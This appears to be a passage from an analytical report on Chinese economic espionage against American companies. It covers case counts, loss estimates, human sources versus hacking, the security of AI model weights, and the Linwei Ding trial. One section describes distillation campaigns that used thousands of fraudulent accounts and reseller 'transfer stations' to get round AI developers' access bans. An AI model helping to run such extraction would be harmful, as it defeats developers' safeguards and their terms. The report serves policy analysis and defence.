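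The FBI opens a case when it has a suspicion it thinks is worth pursuing. Many cases end without charges, sometimes because the suspicion was wrong and sometimes because agents prefer to watch a spy, expel a diplomat or turn a source. Outsiders can't tell these outcomes apart, and the bureau does not publish the files they would need.

### The CSIS list of cases

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists 224 reported instances, about ten a year, in its *Survey of Chinese Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2023). Outsiders can check the list. Some instances ended in convictions, while others rest on charges or press reports.

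About 54 per cent of the cases on the CSIS list concerned commercial technology, 29 per cent military technology and 17 per cent information about civilian agencies or politicians, so only some of them are economic espionage. CSIS leaves out spying on American companies inside China, most attempts to smuggle controlled goods, and more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies accused Chinese ones of taking intellectual property. Those exclusions make sense for a list of state espionage, but they omit many disputes in which nobody could establish a state's role.

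CSIS attributes 49 per cent of cases to Chinese military or government employees, 41 per cent to private Chinese citizens and 10 per cent to people who were not Chinese, mostly Americans recruited by Chinese officials. Hacking was involved in 46 per cent of cases. State-affiliated hackers were behind most of those, so a good part of the 49 per cent was probably hacking rather than officers meeting sources. The remaining 54 per cent were not all human theft, and some cases, like the turbofan operation, used both hacking and human sources.

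Counting companies, stolen documents or years of activity instead of cases would also give different shares. The turbofan indictment covered 13 companies and more than five years of intrusions, yet it could be a single entry on such a list, the same as an engineer who copied one set of drawings.

### How the loss estimates reach their totals

The most quoted figure for the cost of stolen American ideas is $225 billion to $600 billion a year. It comes from the 2017 update by the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private body usually called the IP Commission. The range covers three kinds of loss, caused by thieves of every nationality, including Americans, though people often cite it as the cost of Chinese spying.

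| Part of the estimate | Low | High | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit and pirated goods | $29 billion | $41 billion | A fifth of the fakes' estimated value displaced real sales |
| Pirated software | $18 billion | $18 billion | Losses equal 0.1 per cent of US GDP |
| Trade-secret theft | $180 billion | $540 billion | Losses equal 1 to 3 per cent of US GDP |
| Total | $227 billion | $599 billion | |

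Trade secrets make up about four-fifths of the low total and nine-tenths of the high one, so both totals depend mostly on the assumption of 1 to 3 per cent. The commission took that range from *Economic Impact of Trade Secret Theft* (2014), by the accounting firm PwC and the Center for Responsible Enterprise and Trade. The study based its estimate on comparisons rather than a count of thefts. It looked at the size of other activities relative to the economy, including research spending, employee fraud, tax evasion, corruption and drug trafficking, and assumed that trade-secret theft was of a similar order.

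There is no particular reason why it should be. At 0.1 per cent of GDP, the rate the commission used for software, trade-secret theft would cost $18 billion and the low total would drop to $65 billion. At 3 per cent, the annual loss would exceed the roughly $500 billion the United States spent on research and development in 2015. That is possible, since secrets include old research and customer lists, but it would need a great deal of evidence to be believable. In its first report, in 2013, the commission estimated the losses at about $300 billion because it judged them comparable to American exports to Asia.

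Adding up known cases gives a much lower total. In 2012 the FBI put the losses in its pending economic-espionage cases at more than $13 billion. That figure excludes undetected thefts and depends on valuations that victims have an incentive to inflate. A year earlier, the US counterintelligence executive had reviewed academic estimates that ran from $2 billion to $400 billion or more, and called the range so wide "as to be meaningless".

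Even with better data, analysts would still have to decide what to measure. Suppose an AI company spends $100 million developing a training method. A rival could have found the method independently for $30 million, but instead steals it and spends $10 million making it work, saving $20 million. The first company loses $5 million in profit before somebody publishes the method and the advantage disappears. If the two had negotiated a licence instead, the owner would have refused less than $5 million and the rival would have done its own research rather than pay more than $20 million, so the price would have been between those figures. A table of losses could list the theft as $100 million, $20 million or $5 million, and adding these together would count the same event several times.

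Loss figures in court cases also measure different things. In Xiaorong You's case, the $120 million was what chemical companies had spent developing the can coatings, and they still had their formulas afterwards. DuPont's $75 million was an asking price. The $50 million in Xu Yanjun's case was an estimate of the business GE might have lost if a Chinese rival won 1 per cent of the market, and it would have doubled if the judge had assumed 2 per cent.

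Research cost can also understate the loss. DCSA (2021) notes that a company that funds research risks the product failing commercially, and that a thief avoids this risk as well as the expense. If only one project in five succeeds, the company pays for four failures as well as the useful design that the thief takes.

A country's loss can differ from the victim company's. Customers who leave the victim may buy from another company in the same country, and cheaper copies benefit whoever buys them. East Germany gained from its espionage without any measurable change in West German productivity, so one side's gain is a poor guide to the other's loss. Dollar totals also can't measure the harm to an air force when an opponent knows how its engines work.

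### Who gets caught

Most of what is known about human sources comes from spies who were caught, and they are not a random sample. Federal agents found Dongfan Chung and Xiaoqing Zheng through chance connections, without which both men might be missing from the record. A careful source with one contact and no unexplained money is less likely to be caught, so the figures on spies' motives, ages and payments may describe careless spies better than successful ones.

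Detection and arrest rates also differ between methods, so even accurate records can make equally common methods look unequal. Suppose insiders and hackers each commit 100 thefts in one year. Companies notice only 30 of the insider thefts, because copying files looks like ordinary work, but 60 of the hacks, because security software records them. A database of incidents will then contain twice as many hacks as insider thefts. If police arrest a suspect in half of the detected insider cases but only a tenth of the detected hacking cases, because most hackers are abroad, court records will show 15 insiders and 6 hackers. Insider theft will then look two and a half times as common as hacking.

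The invented percentages could just as easily be reversed, and nobody knows the real ones. Hacking makes up 46 per cent of the CSIS list, but its true share would be about 30 per cent if a hacking operation was twice as likely as any other kind to become public, and about 63 per cent if it was half as likely.

Investigators' priorities also affect which cases are recorded. McCallum said in 2022 that MI5 had more than doubled its effort against Chinese activity in three years and was running seven times as many investigations as in 2018. Some of that increase must reflect the extra staff, who would have found more cases in 2018 too. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, directed prosecutors to look for cases involving China. Spying by an ally, or by a state that few officers are assigned to watch, is more likely to be missing from the statistics.

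Universities are a weak point in American efforts to detect espionage. FBI officials told auditors that they rely on tips from academic institutions to identify non-traditional collectors, such as students and researchers who gather information for a foreign state. According to GAO's *National Security*, published in October 2026, some institutions do not want to be seen as "turning over" their students, and a collector may not break any law until the information reaches a foreign recipient. The number of cases around a university may therefore depend partly on how well its administrators get on with the local FBI office.

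The people being counted also adapt. If Tromblay is right that China hid its talent programmes rather than ending them, a later fall in talent-programme cases would not be evidence that fewer recruits were taking secrets.

Finally, cases surface late. Chung was sending material to China by the 1980s and was arrested in 2008. TSMC's former engineer was discovered much sooner, after collecting its files for about two years, but even that is long compared with the working life of an AI model. Some thefts from AI companies in 2025 and 2026 may not become public until the 2030s, if ever. The small number of proven cases so far is therefore consistent with either a small problem or a large one that nobody has yet uncovered.

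## Human sources compared with hacking and model distillation

Case counts cannot show which channel brings a state the most technology, but the channels can be compared by what they give access to, what resources they require and what happens when they fail. Distillation is included because it can give a rival some of a model's abilities without recruiting a source inside the company or hacking its computers.

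### How the channels differ

| | Human source | Hacking | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | What one person can open, hear or explain, including offline systems | Connected computers at many companies | Abilities that appear in a model's answers |
| Volume | From one sentence to thousands of files | Often gigabytes or more | Up to millions of answers |
| Speed | Often months to recruit, then quick | Hours to months | Can start on the day a model comes out |
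| Cost | Officers' time, travel and payments | Skilled hackers, and tools they can reuse | Access fees, and computing to train on the answers |
| Risk to the collector | Arrest of the source or officer | Indictment, with arrest likely only abroad | Blocked accounts, possibly sanctions |
| Deniability | Poor once police catch an officer | Fair, since criminals use similar tools | Good for the state, since companies have their own motives |
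| Duration | Years, if the source keeps the job | Until defenders find the intrusion | Until the developer blocks it, though new accounts can restart it |
| Tacit knowledge | Yes, if the source has the skill | Very little | Very little, since it copies the model's skills and not the engineers' |

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that insiders start with valid passwords and know the company's systems, while an outside attacker first has to get past its defences. But a source can usually provide secrets from only one employer. Recruitment is also slow. Xu Yanjun spent about a year trying to recruit the GE engineer and never got the fan-blade designs.

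Hackers can take far more material than human sources. US prosecutors allege that Chinese military hackers took at least 1.4 gigabytes from the nuclear company Westinghouse between 2010 and 2012, equivalent to about 700,000 pages of emails and attachments. Dongfan Chung had about 300,000 pages in and under his house after three decades. Someone still has to find the useful pages among those the hackers take, as the Stasi's evaluators did with their material.

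A hacker who travels abroad risks arrest. In July 2025 Italy arrested Xu Zewei, an employee of a Shanghai technology company. US prosecutors accuse him of hacking for the city's state security bureau. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of sabotage and hidden loyalties in AI systems, notes that a government caught hacking American companies also faces diplomatic consequences and possible retaliation.

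Hackers, like human sources, can stay in place for years. In August 2025 the US cyber-defence agency CISA and its partners warned that Chinese state hackers were seeking long-term access to critical infrastructure networks around the world, though that campaign was not mainly about trade secrets.

### A formula for comparing channels

A simple formula combines the most important of these differences:

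Expected gain = chance of access × share usable after absorption × value of the secret − cost

Suppose an unpublished training method is worth $100 million to a foreign laboratory. An intelligence service thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of recruiting an engineer who knows the method. Because the engineer could explain it, the laboratory would get 80 per cent of its value. The expected gain before costs is 0.10 × 0.80 × $100 million, or $8 million.

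Hackers have a 30 per cent chance of getting the company's files on the method. The files are incomplete and come with nobody to explain them, so the laboratory could use only 20 per cent of the method's value. The expected value of hacking is therefore 0.30 × 0.20, or 6 per cent of the full value, which is $6 million. If better tools double the hackers' chance to 60 per cent, the expected value rises to $12 million and hacking is worth more than the human source. The two are worth the same when the hackers' chance is 40 per cent.

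Costs can also reverse the ranking. If recruiting the engineer costs $3 million and the intrusion costs $500,000, the source nets $5 million and the original hacking attempt nets $5.5 million. For a method worth $500 million, at the same costs, the source would net $37 million and hacking $29.5 million. An expensive human operation therefore makes more sense for a very valuable secret than for an ordinary one.

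All these numbers are invented, and nobody outside an intelligence service could supply the real ones. The formula also leaves out time. If recruitment takes long enough for the method to lose half its value, the source's $8 million falls to $4 million. The cost should also include the damage from being caught, which is hard to estimate in advance. A state can also combine channels, since an insider can let hackers in, as in the turbofan case, or explain the files the hackers took.

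### The case that insiders do the most damage

Tromblay calls insiders the most damaging channel in Chinese economic espionage, partly because they can keep a sponsor up to date. Insiders can also steal physical objects, which hackers can't download. Weiqiang Zhang bred rice at Ventria Bioscience, an American company that grew medically useful proteins in rice seeds. Like model weights, the seeds contained the result of years of work. In 2013 Zhang helped arrange a visit by Chinese crop researchers, and customs officers found seeds in the visitors' luggage as they were leaving. The FBI then found two kinds of seed in Zhang's freezer that only Ventria produced and that matched seeds from the luggage. In 2017 a court convicted him of conspiring to steal trade secrets.

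Victims may also take a long time to notice an insider. Tromblay writes that Avago learned it had lost its filter technology only when Wei Pang's former boss visited him in Tianjin and recognised the technology in his laboratory.

Leading AI companies have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state intelligence service, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists insiders among the most significant risks to model weights and warns that states are seeking American AI technology through recruitment and deceptive remote hiring.

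This evidence shows that companies are vulnerable to insiders, but not that they have lost more to insiders than to hackers. Tromblay does not add up the losses from each channel. Hacking features in 46 per cent of the cases on the CSIS list, but the list does not measure damage.

### The case for cyber theft

The main advantage of hacking over human sources is that one campaign can reach many companies. In January 2010 Google announced that attackers had broken into its network from China and stolen intellectual property. The attackers, whose campaign became known as Operation Aurora, took parts of Google's source code and also targeted several dozen other companies, including Intel and Morgan Stanley. An intelligence service would have needed many recruits to get inside all of them.

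The attackers got into Google after an employee clicked a link in a message in 2009. The employee helped them unwittingly and was not a source in any useful sense. But in early 2010, Google was also investigating whether staff at its China office had assisted the attack, according to a Reuters report that Tromblay cites. No public finding shows that they did.

The New York Times reported that investigators had traced the attack to Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a vocational school that trained computer scientists for the Chinese military. Both schools denied involvement. Hackers often route attacks through other people's computers, so tracing the attack to a campus did not prove that anyone there took part, let alone that the government had ordered it.

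The security company McAfee soon identified another campaign, which it called Night Dragon. Since 2008 its hackers had been collecting bids and information about possible drilling sites from American oil companies. In one case they used an email that appeared to come from an employee of Marathon Oil. A rival can use such information as soon as it reads it, so the usable share in the formula would be close to 100 per cent, and a human source's explanations would add little.

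The same applies to much of what the United States described in May 2014, when it brought its first criminal charges against another state's hackers for economic espionage. It charged five officers of Unit 61398, a hacking unit of the Chinese army. Prosecutors alleged that the officers had taken technical designs from Westinghouse. But they also alleged that the officers had read messages between SolarWorld, a solar panel maker, and its lawyers in a dispute over cheap Chinese imports, and internal discussions at the aluminium company Alcoa about a partnership with a Chinese state-owned firm. A negotiator can use knowledge of the other side's position almost immediately.

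China denied the charges, and none of the five has stood trial. The indictment may still have deterred some hacking by showing that American investigators could identify individual officers.

It also helped set the stage for the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi. The fall in intrusions that FireEye counted may be partly due to the agreement, the pressure that preceded it, the reorganisation of the Chinese military, or better concealment.

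Later indictments are good evidence that hacking did not stop. In 2018 US prosecutors charged two hackers linked to the Ministry of State Security over a campaign against companies in many industries from 2006 to 2018. The alleged Hainan campaign, which also lasted until 2018, targeted an American airline and two defence contractors, among others. But neither indictment shows how the amount of hacking changed after 2015. Some of the hacking may also have fallen outside the agreement, because a state that steals a contractor's naval research can claim a military purpose.

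If the agreement did reduce hacking, it could have pushed China towards human sources. The work of Xu and his colleagues is poor evidence of such a shift. Xu first approached the GE engineer in March 2017, after the agreement, but he and his colleagues had been inviting foreign experts to China since 2013, two years before it.

### How RAND ranks attackers

Much of the discussion of security at AI companies uses the framework in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The framework ranks attackers by the resources behind an operation, not by whether they use people or computers. The lowest of its five categories is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. The second-highest is an operation with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million, and the leading states can each carry out more than 100 of these annually. The highest is an operation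 with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, which only the most capable states could mount.

A lone insider falls in the middle category, alongside criminal groups of about ten professional hackers with up to $1 million. The insider has far less money and skill than such a group, but much better access. RAND grouped the two because defending against each takes a similar investment, although the defences differ. A state that recruits an insider belongs in a higher category, since it can add hackers, money and legal cover to that person's access.

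The framework matches each category to a level of security that should stop it. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 distinct attack methods in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The human ones include bribery, extortion, seduction and placing a candidate in a job. The basic defence for weights is to keep them on a few servers and reduce the number of people with access. This makes each remaining person more valuable to a foreign service, but leaves fewer people to watch.

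That defence suits algorithmic secrets less well. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to cover them in July 2026, they added six methods, bringing the total to 44. The new methods include drawing a secret out in conversation, approaching former employees and looking over someone's shoulder. A thief can learn a training method by watching a screen, but one who wants model weights can at most see something that helps in getting them, such as a password.

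The 20 experts consulted for the new study consistently named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat. This small panel judged which attacks were feasible rather than counting thefts. They also included unintended leaks, such as an employee saying too much at a conference, so their ranking is not evidence that recruited spies cause most losses. Their view still makes sense for secrets short enough to tell someone in a sentence.

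Other researchers have begun to turn RAND's highest level into detailed requirements for AI data centres, in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

### How distillation works as a channel

Training a model on a stronger one's answers can take little material. For a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

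A distiller needs neither a spy nor an intrusion, because the American company supplies the answers itself. But Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, and distillers there have used resellers and false accounts to get it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

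Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, faster than any intelligence service could recruit a new source. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. A busy programmer could also reach the average of about 1,160 exchanges per account in that time, so a distiller who spreads the work this way is hard to spot from any one account.

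Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders cannot check those records, and the company has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with the laboratories and supports export controls on chips.

The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of what a laboratory gained. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the February total, but it sometimes asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which can be much more useful for training than a routine reply. According to Lawfare, Google reported an attack of only 100,000 queries, still 20 times the number of answers the Shanghai researchers used.

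### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. They named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies described a grey market of "transfer stations", resellers that hide where a request comes from, and said that operators automatically switched routes when a developer blocked one.

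They wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than government direction. AsiaOne reports that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models. On this evidence, the campaigns look more like companies breaking their suppliers' terms for commercial reasons than like economic espionage, although the state may benefit. The system of published goals and rewards would produce the same pattern without any orders.

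A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the accusation as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments.

Their defence is partly right. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers over their training data. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, adds that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese models. But using models that Chinese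 companies published for others to use is different from opening thousands of accounts under false names to get round a ban.

### How much distillation explains

The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. They said it had helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones while reducing the cost of research and computing (Edwards, 2026, *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns*). A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks said Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

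DeepSeek said that its $5.6 million training cost covered only the computing for one final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The agencies objected that the figure leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation, but DeepSeek had not presented it as the full cost of the model.

To measure the effect, a laboratory would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled answers. The Chinese companies could do this, but they have no reason to publish the result. For now, it is safer to treat distillation as one factor among several, because the companies also published methods of their own and the agencies have not shown publicly how much each model gained from American answers.

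Unlike stolen weights, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. The distiller also needs chips to train and run its own model, and learns little about how the developer made the original. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation too heavily could stifle original research and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. In the formula, access is likely and fairly cheap, but the usable share is limited and a laboratory has to repeat the work when a better model appears.

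### Which channel suits each AI secret

Hackers, or insiders who can log in to the servers, are best placed to steal model weights. The file works equally well however the thief took it, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the chance of access and the cost. But a leading model's size makes it harder to transfer the file slowly without being noticed, which gives an insider with a portable drive an advantage if the company fails to block such drives. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025. A rival that can accept a weaker model can use distillation instead, which is cheaper.

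Human sources are generally better for obtaining algorithmic secrets, because a researcher can describe a method, say which parts matter and recall what failed. Hacking can still work well if employees discuss their methods in writing, as the 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messages showed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen method can improve several generations of models, while stolen weights provide only one model. A laboratory that already has chips and good engineers may therefore prefer a source who knows the method.

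Curated training data is a good target for hackers, particularly if a supplier has weaker security than the AI company. Distillation can also replace some of it, since a strong model's answers can be used as training data. Either a hacker or an insider can copy the files containing chip and data-centre designs, and a contractor's network may be the easiest place to find them. Acquiring a chip-manufacturing process still requires hiring experienced engineers.

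The best channel for obtaining release and investment plans is whichever is fastest. An intruder who can already read executives' email can get the plans immediately, but a recorder or a talkative employee may be the only way to learn what executives decided in a meeting and never wrote down.

### How AI-assisted hacking changes the balance

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two AI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help, though no defenders were trying to stop them. If attackers can do the same to real companies, hacking will become cheaper and more likely to succeed. In the earlier example, doubling the hackers' chance of success was enough to make the human source the worse choice.

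AI could also make stolen files easier to use. A model that reads code well can explain an unfamiliar program or suggest what is missing from an incomplete document. If that raised the usable share of the hackers' files from 20 to 30 per cent, hacking would yield 0.09 of the secret's value, more than the human source, even if the hackers' access did not improve. Models would help less with skills that nobody has written down.

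But defenders can use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker does. Companies can also take their most valuable systems off the internet. If these measures cut the hackers' chance in the example from 30 to 10 per cent, hacking would yield only 0.02 of the value, a quarter of what the source offers. People with access to the protected systems would then become more attractive targets.

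Cold War espionage offers a precedent, because strong ciphers made people with access to the keys more valuable. The Soviet Union could not easily break the US Navy's modern ciphers by mathematics alone, but John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, sold the KGB the keys. His spy ring lasted from the late 1960s until 1985.

Both effects are likely, but at different companies. A small supplier with poor security may lose its files to an automated attack, so a foreign service would have little reason to spend a year recruiting someone there. At a laboratory that keeps its weights on isolated machines, the service may need an employee's help just to get started. Companies could also create new openings by giving an internal AI assistant broad access to their code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such an assistant may reveal restricted work to employees who are not supposed to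 see it. A recruited junior engineer could then obtain secrets that once required a source on the project itself.

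## Proving in court that a theft served a foreign state

To convict someone of economic espionage, a prosecutor has to prove both the theft and whom the thief meant to help. The main American law is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which Congress passed partly because older laws on stolen property dealt with physical goods and applied poorly to copied information.

### The two crimes in the Economic Espionage Act

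Section 1831 of the Act covers economic espionage, and section 1832 covers the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. Both punish anyone who knowingly takes, copies or passes on a trade secret without permission, or who receives or keeps one knowing it was stolen. Both also cover attempts and conspiracies, so a jury could convict Xu Yanjun even though he never got the fan-blade designs.

| | Section 1831: economic espionage | Section 1832: theft of trade secrets |
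|---|---|---|
| Who gains | The thief intends or knows that the offence will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent | The thief intends an economic benefit for someone other than the owner |
| Harm to the owner | No proof needed | The thief intends or knows that the offence will injure the owner |
| Link to trade | No proof needed | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
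| Maximum for a person | 15 years and $5 million | 10 years and, normally, $250,000 |
| Maximum for an organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

A foreign instrumentality is an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A state-owned company or a public university can qualify, but a private company does not qualify just because it is Chinese. A foreign agent is a government's officer, employee or representative.

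Prosecutors can prove economic espionage under Section 1831 without showing that a foreign government sponsored the theft, the appeal court held in Xiaoqing Zheng's case. In June 2025 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, agreed and added that no government need have received the secret. The benefit to the foreign state can be reputational, strategic or tactical rather than economic, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). Prosecutors must still prove what the thief intended or knew when committing the offence.

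### Evidence of intent

Prosecutors usually use communications, payments or a documented relationship to prove that a theft served a foreign state, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. In Dongfan Chung's case, the evidence included letters that Chinese aviation officials sent him in the 1980s. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so they could not charge him over the letters themselves. But Judge Graber accepted them as evidence of why Chung still had Boeing's documents in 2006.

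An application for state money is weaker evidence, because the applicant may only want the money. In 2009 a jury in San Jose tried two engineers accused of taking chip designs for a company that would seek funds from China's 863 Program. It acquitted them on some counts and could not agree on the others.

State ownership does not guarantee a conviction either. Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese chipmaker, stood trial over memory-chip secrets from the American company Micron. If the company had knowingly taken them, prosecutors could easily have shown that the theft benefited a foreign instrumentality, but a judge acquitted it of economic espionage in 2024, the Daily Journal reported. In February 2026, a Washington jury acquitted a former senior adviser to the Federal Reserve of conspiring to steal confidential data for Chinese intelligence (Berg, 2026, *Ex-Fed Adviser Acquitted Of Espionage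 Conspiracy Charge*).

Section 2 of Britain's National Security Act 2023 creates a trade-secret offence with a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. Prosecutors can prove the link to a state by showing either that the defendant intended to benefit a foreign power, or that the defendant acted for or on behalf of one, for example at its direction or with its money, and knew this or ought reasonably to have known it. The second route covers people who ignored obvious signs of who was behind a request, which the American law does not clearly do. But the American law explicitly covers benefits to state-controlled companies, while the British definition of a foreign power lists governments, their agencies and governing parties.

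### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-known American prosecution over AI secrets failed on the question of intent. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who moved to California at 23, joined Google in 2019 after working for two chip-design companies. He worked on clustering, which means connecting thousands of chips to train one large model. This gave him access to internal documents about Google's own AI chips and the Nvidia chips it used, according to The Wire China, which has the fullest account of the trial.

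From May 2022 Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A Google security employee testified that this removed details such as authors' names and folder locations, which the company's monitoring software used to recognise confidential material.

By April 2023 Ding had uploaded 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The charges concerned only the 105 documents, totaling more than 2,000 pages, that prosecutors said contained trade secrets. Those documents described Google's chips, the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, and a network card that moves data between them, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to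 anybody.

### The companies in China

Ding had been talking to a recruiter in China since August 2020. Several companies turned him down, one because he had too little experience developing graphics chips. In April 2022 the recruiter introduced him to Yuan Ye, chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi, a private start-up that worked on data security. Ding spoke to Yuan in May, the month of the first uploads, and in June Yuan offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month.

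In August Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's staff about Google's internal library, and asked whether any of it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once someone had left the job. American courts draw a similar distinction between an employer's secrets and an employee's skill. But Ding still worked at Google, and by then he had uploaded nearly 600 documents.

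In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the two men planned to build a supercomputer for training language models. Investors declined to fund it, and Ding left Rongshu in late April. He then applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing firm that trains and invests in start-up founders. Prosecutors said he listed a Google vice-president he had never met as a referee, using an email account Ding had created. Ding downloaded a voice-changing program the day before the referee was due to speak to MiraclePlus by phone. It is unclear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus accepted him.

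Ding registered his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, in October 2023 and began to approach state bodies. He told MiraclePlus's founder that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan if the founder took part in some way. He also met officials of a government industrial zone in Chongqing and signed a cooperation agreement with a university research institute in Sichuan. In November he presented the company at a MiraclePlus event in Beijing. On a slide, he said that his team had developed Google's platform and would "replicate and upgrade it" for Chinese conditions.

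Around the beginning of December, Ding applied to a talent programme run by a Shanghai district. He wrote that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure for AI.

### How Google found out

Google questioned Ding by video call on 8 December 2023 about a separate upload of 66 files. He was in China, but an intern was swiping Ding's badge at the office in California, apparently without knowing why he was away. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. That month Ding downloaded the stolen files from his personal account to his own computer.

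Ding resigned on 26 December. Two days later somebody outside Google told the company about the Beijing presentation, and Google cut off his access and searched its records. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress*, Chhabria later barred prosecutors from using Ding's statements from that morning because the agents had not read him his rights, but admitted the evidence from his devices.

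### The verdict and the acquittal

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they expanded the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. His lawyers told the jury that he had taken notes for his own use and that being a bad employee was not a crime. Their expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the 105 documents. Even if the expert was right, that would not by itself defeat a theft charge, because part of a design can also be a valuable secret.

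On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after deliberating for about three hours. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

On 29 June Chhabria refused to overturn Ding's theft convictions, writing that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had uploaded the files to benefit himself and Zhisuan, the company he was forming, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he overturned Ding's convictions on all seven counts of economic espionage and acquitted him of them. The test was whether any rational jury could have found beyond reasonable doubt that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

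Chhabria's order gave three reasons for deciding that none could. Nothing at the trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. The evidence suggested only that between September and December 2023 he developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The uploads had ended months earlier, in April. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

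Ding stands convicted of seven counts of trade-secret theft, so it is wrong to call him a convicted spy, as many accounts still do. A Voice of America report from October 2026, reposted in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), said he had been convicted of economic espionage and did not mention the acquittal.

### The arguments for the jury and for the judge

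The jury had reasonable grounds for its verdict. People seldom write down why they steal, so jurors often have to infer earlier intent from later behaviour. Ding eventually courted state-owned companies and promised to help China catch up. Prosecutor Casey Boome argued that Ding could have formed this plan as early as May 2022, and said it would be "remarkable" to rule that no rational juror could think so, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

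The jury could also have doubted the distinction between making money from a government and benefiting it. A state company that buys a working supercomputer benefits from it, and the seller knows that. Chhabria had accepted in 2025 that intending to provide services directly to government bodies could be enough for the charge.

The timing is a much better reason for the acquittal. When Ding uploaded the first documents, he was discussing a job at a private data-security company. He apparently didn't plan the supercomputer business until nine months later, and the meetings with state bodies came the autumn after that. The gap is shorter for the last uploads, in April 2023, when he was already seeking investors for the supercomputer. But the investors he met then were venture-capital firms, and prosecutors had to prove the connection to the state beyond reasonable doubt.

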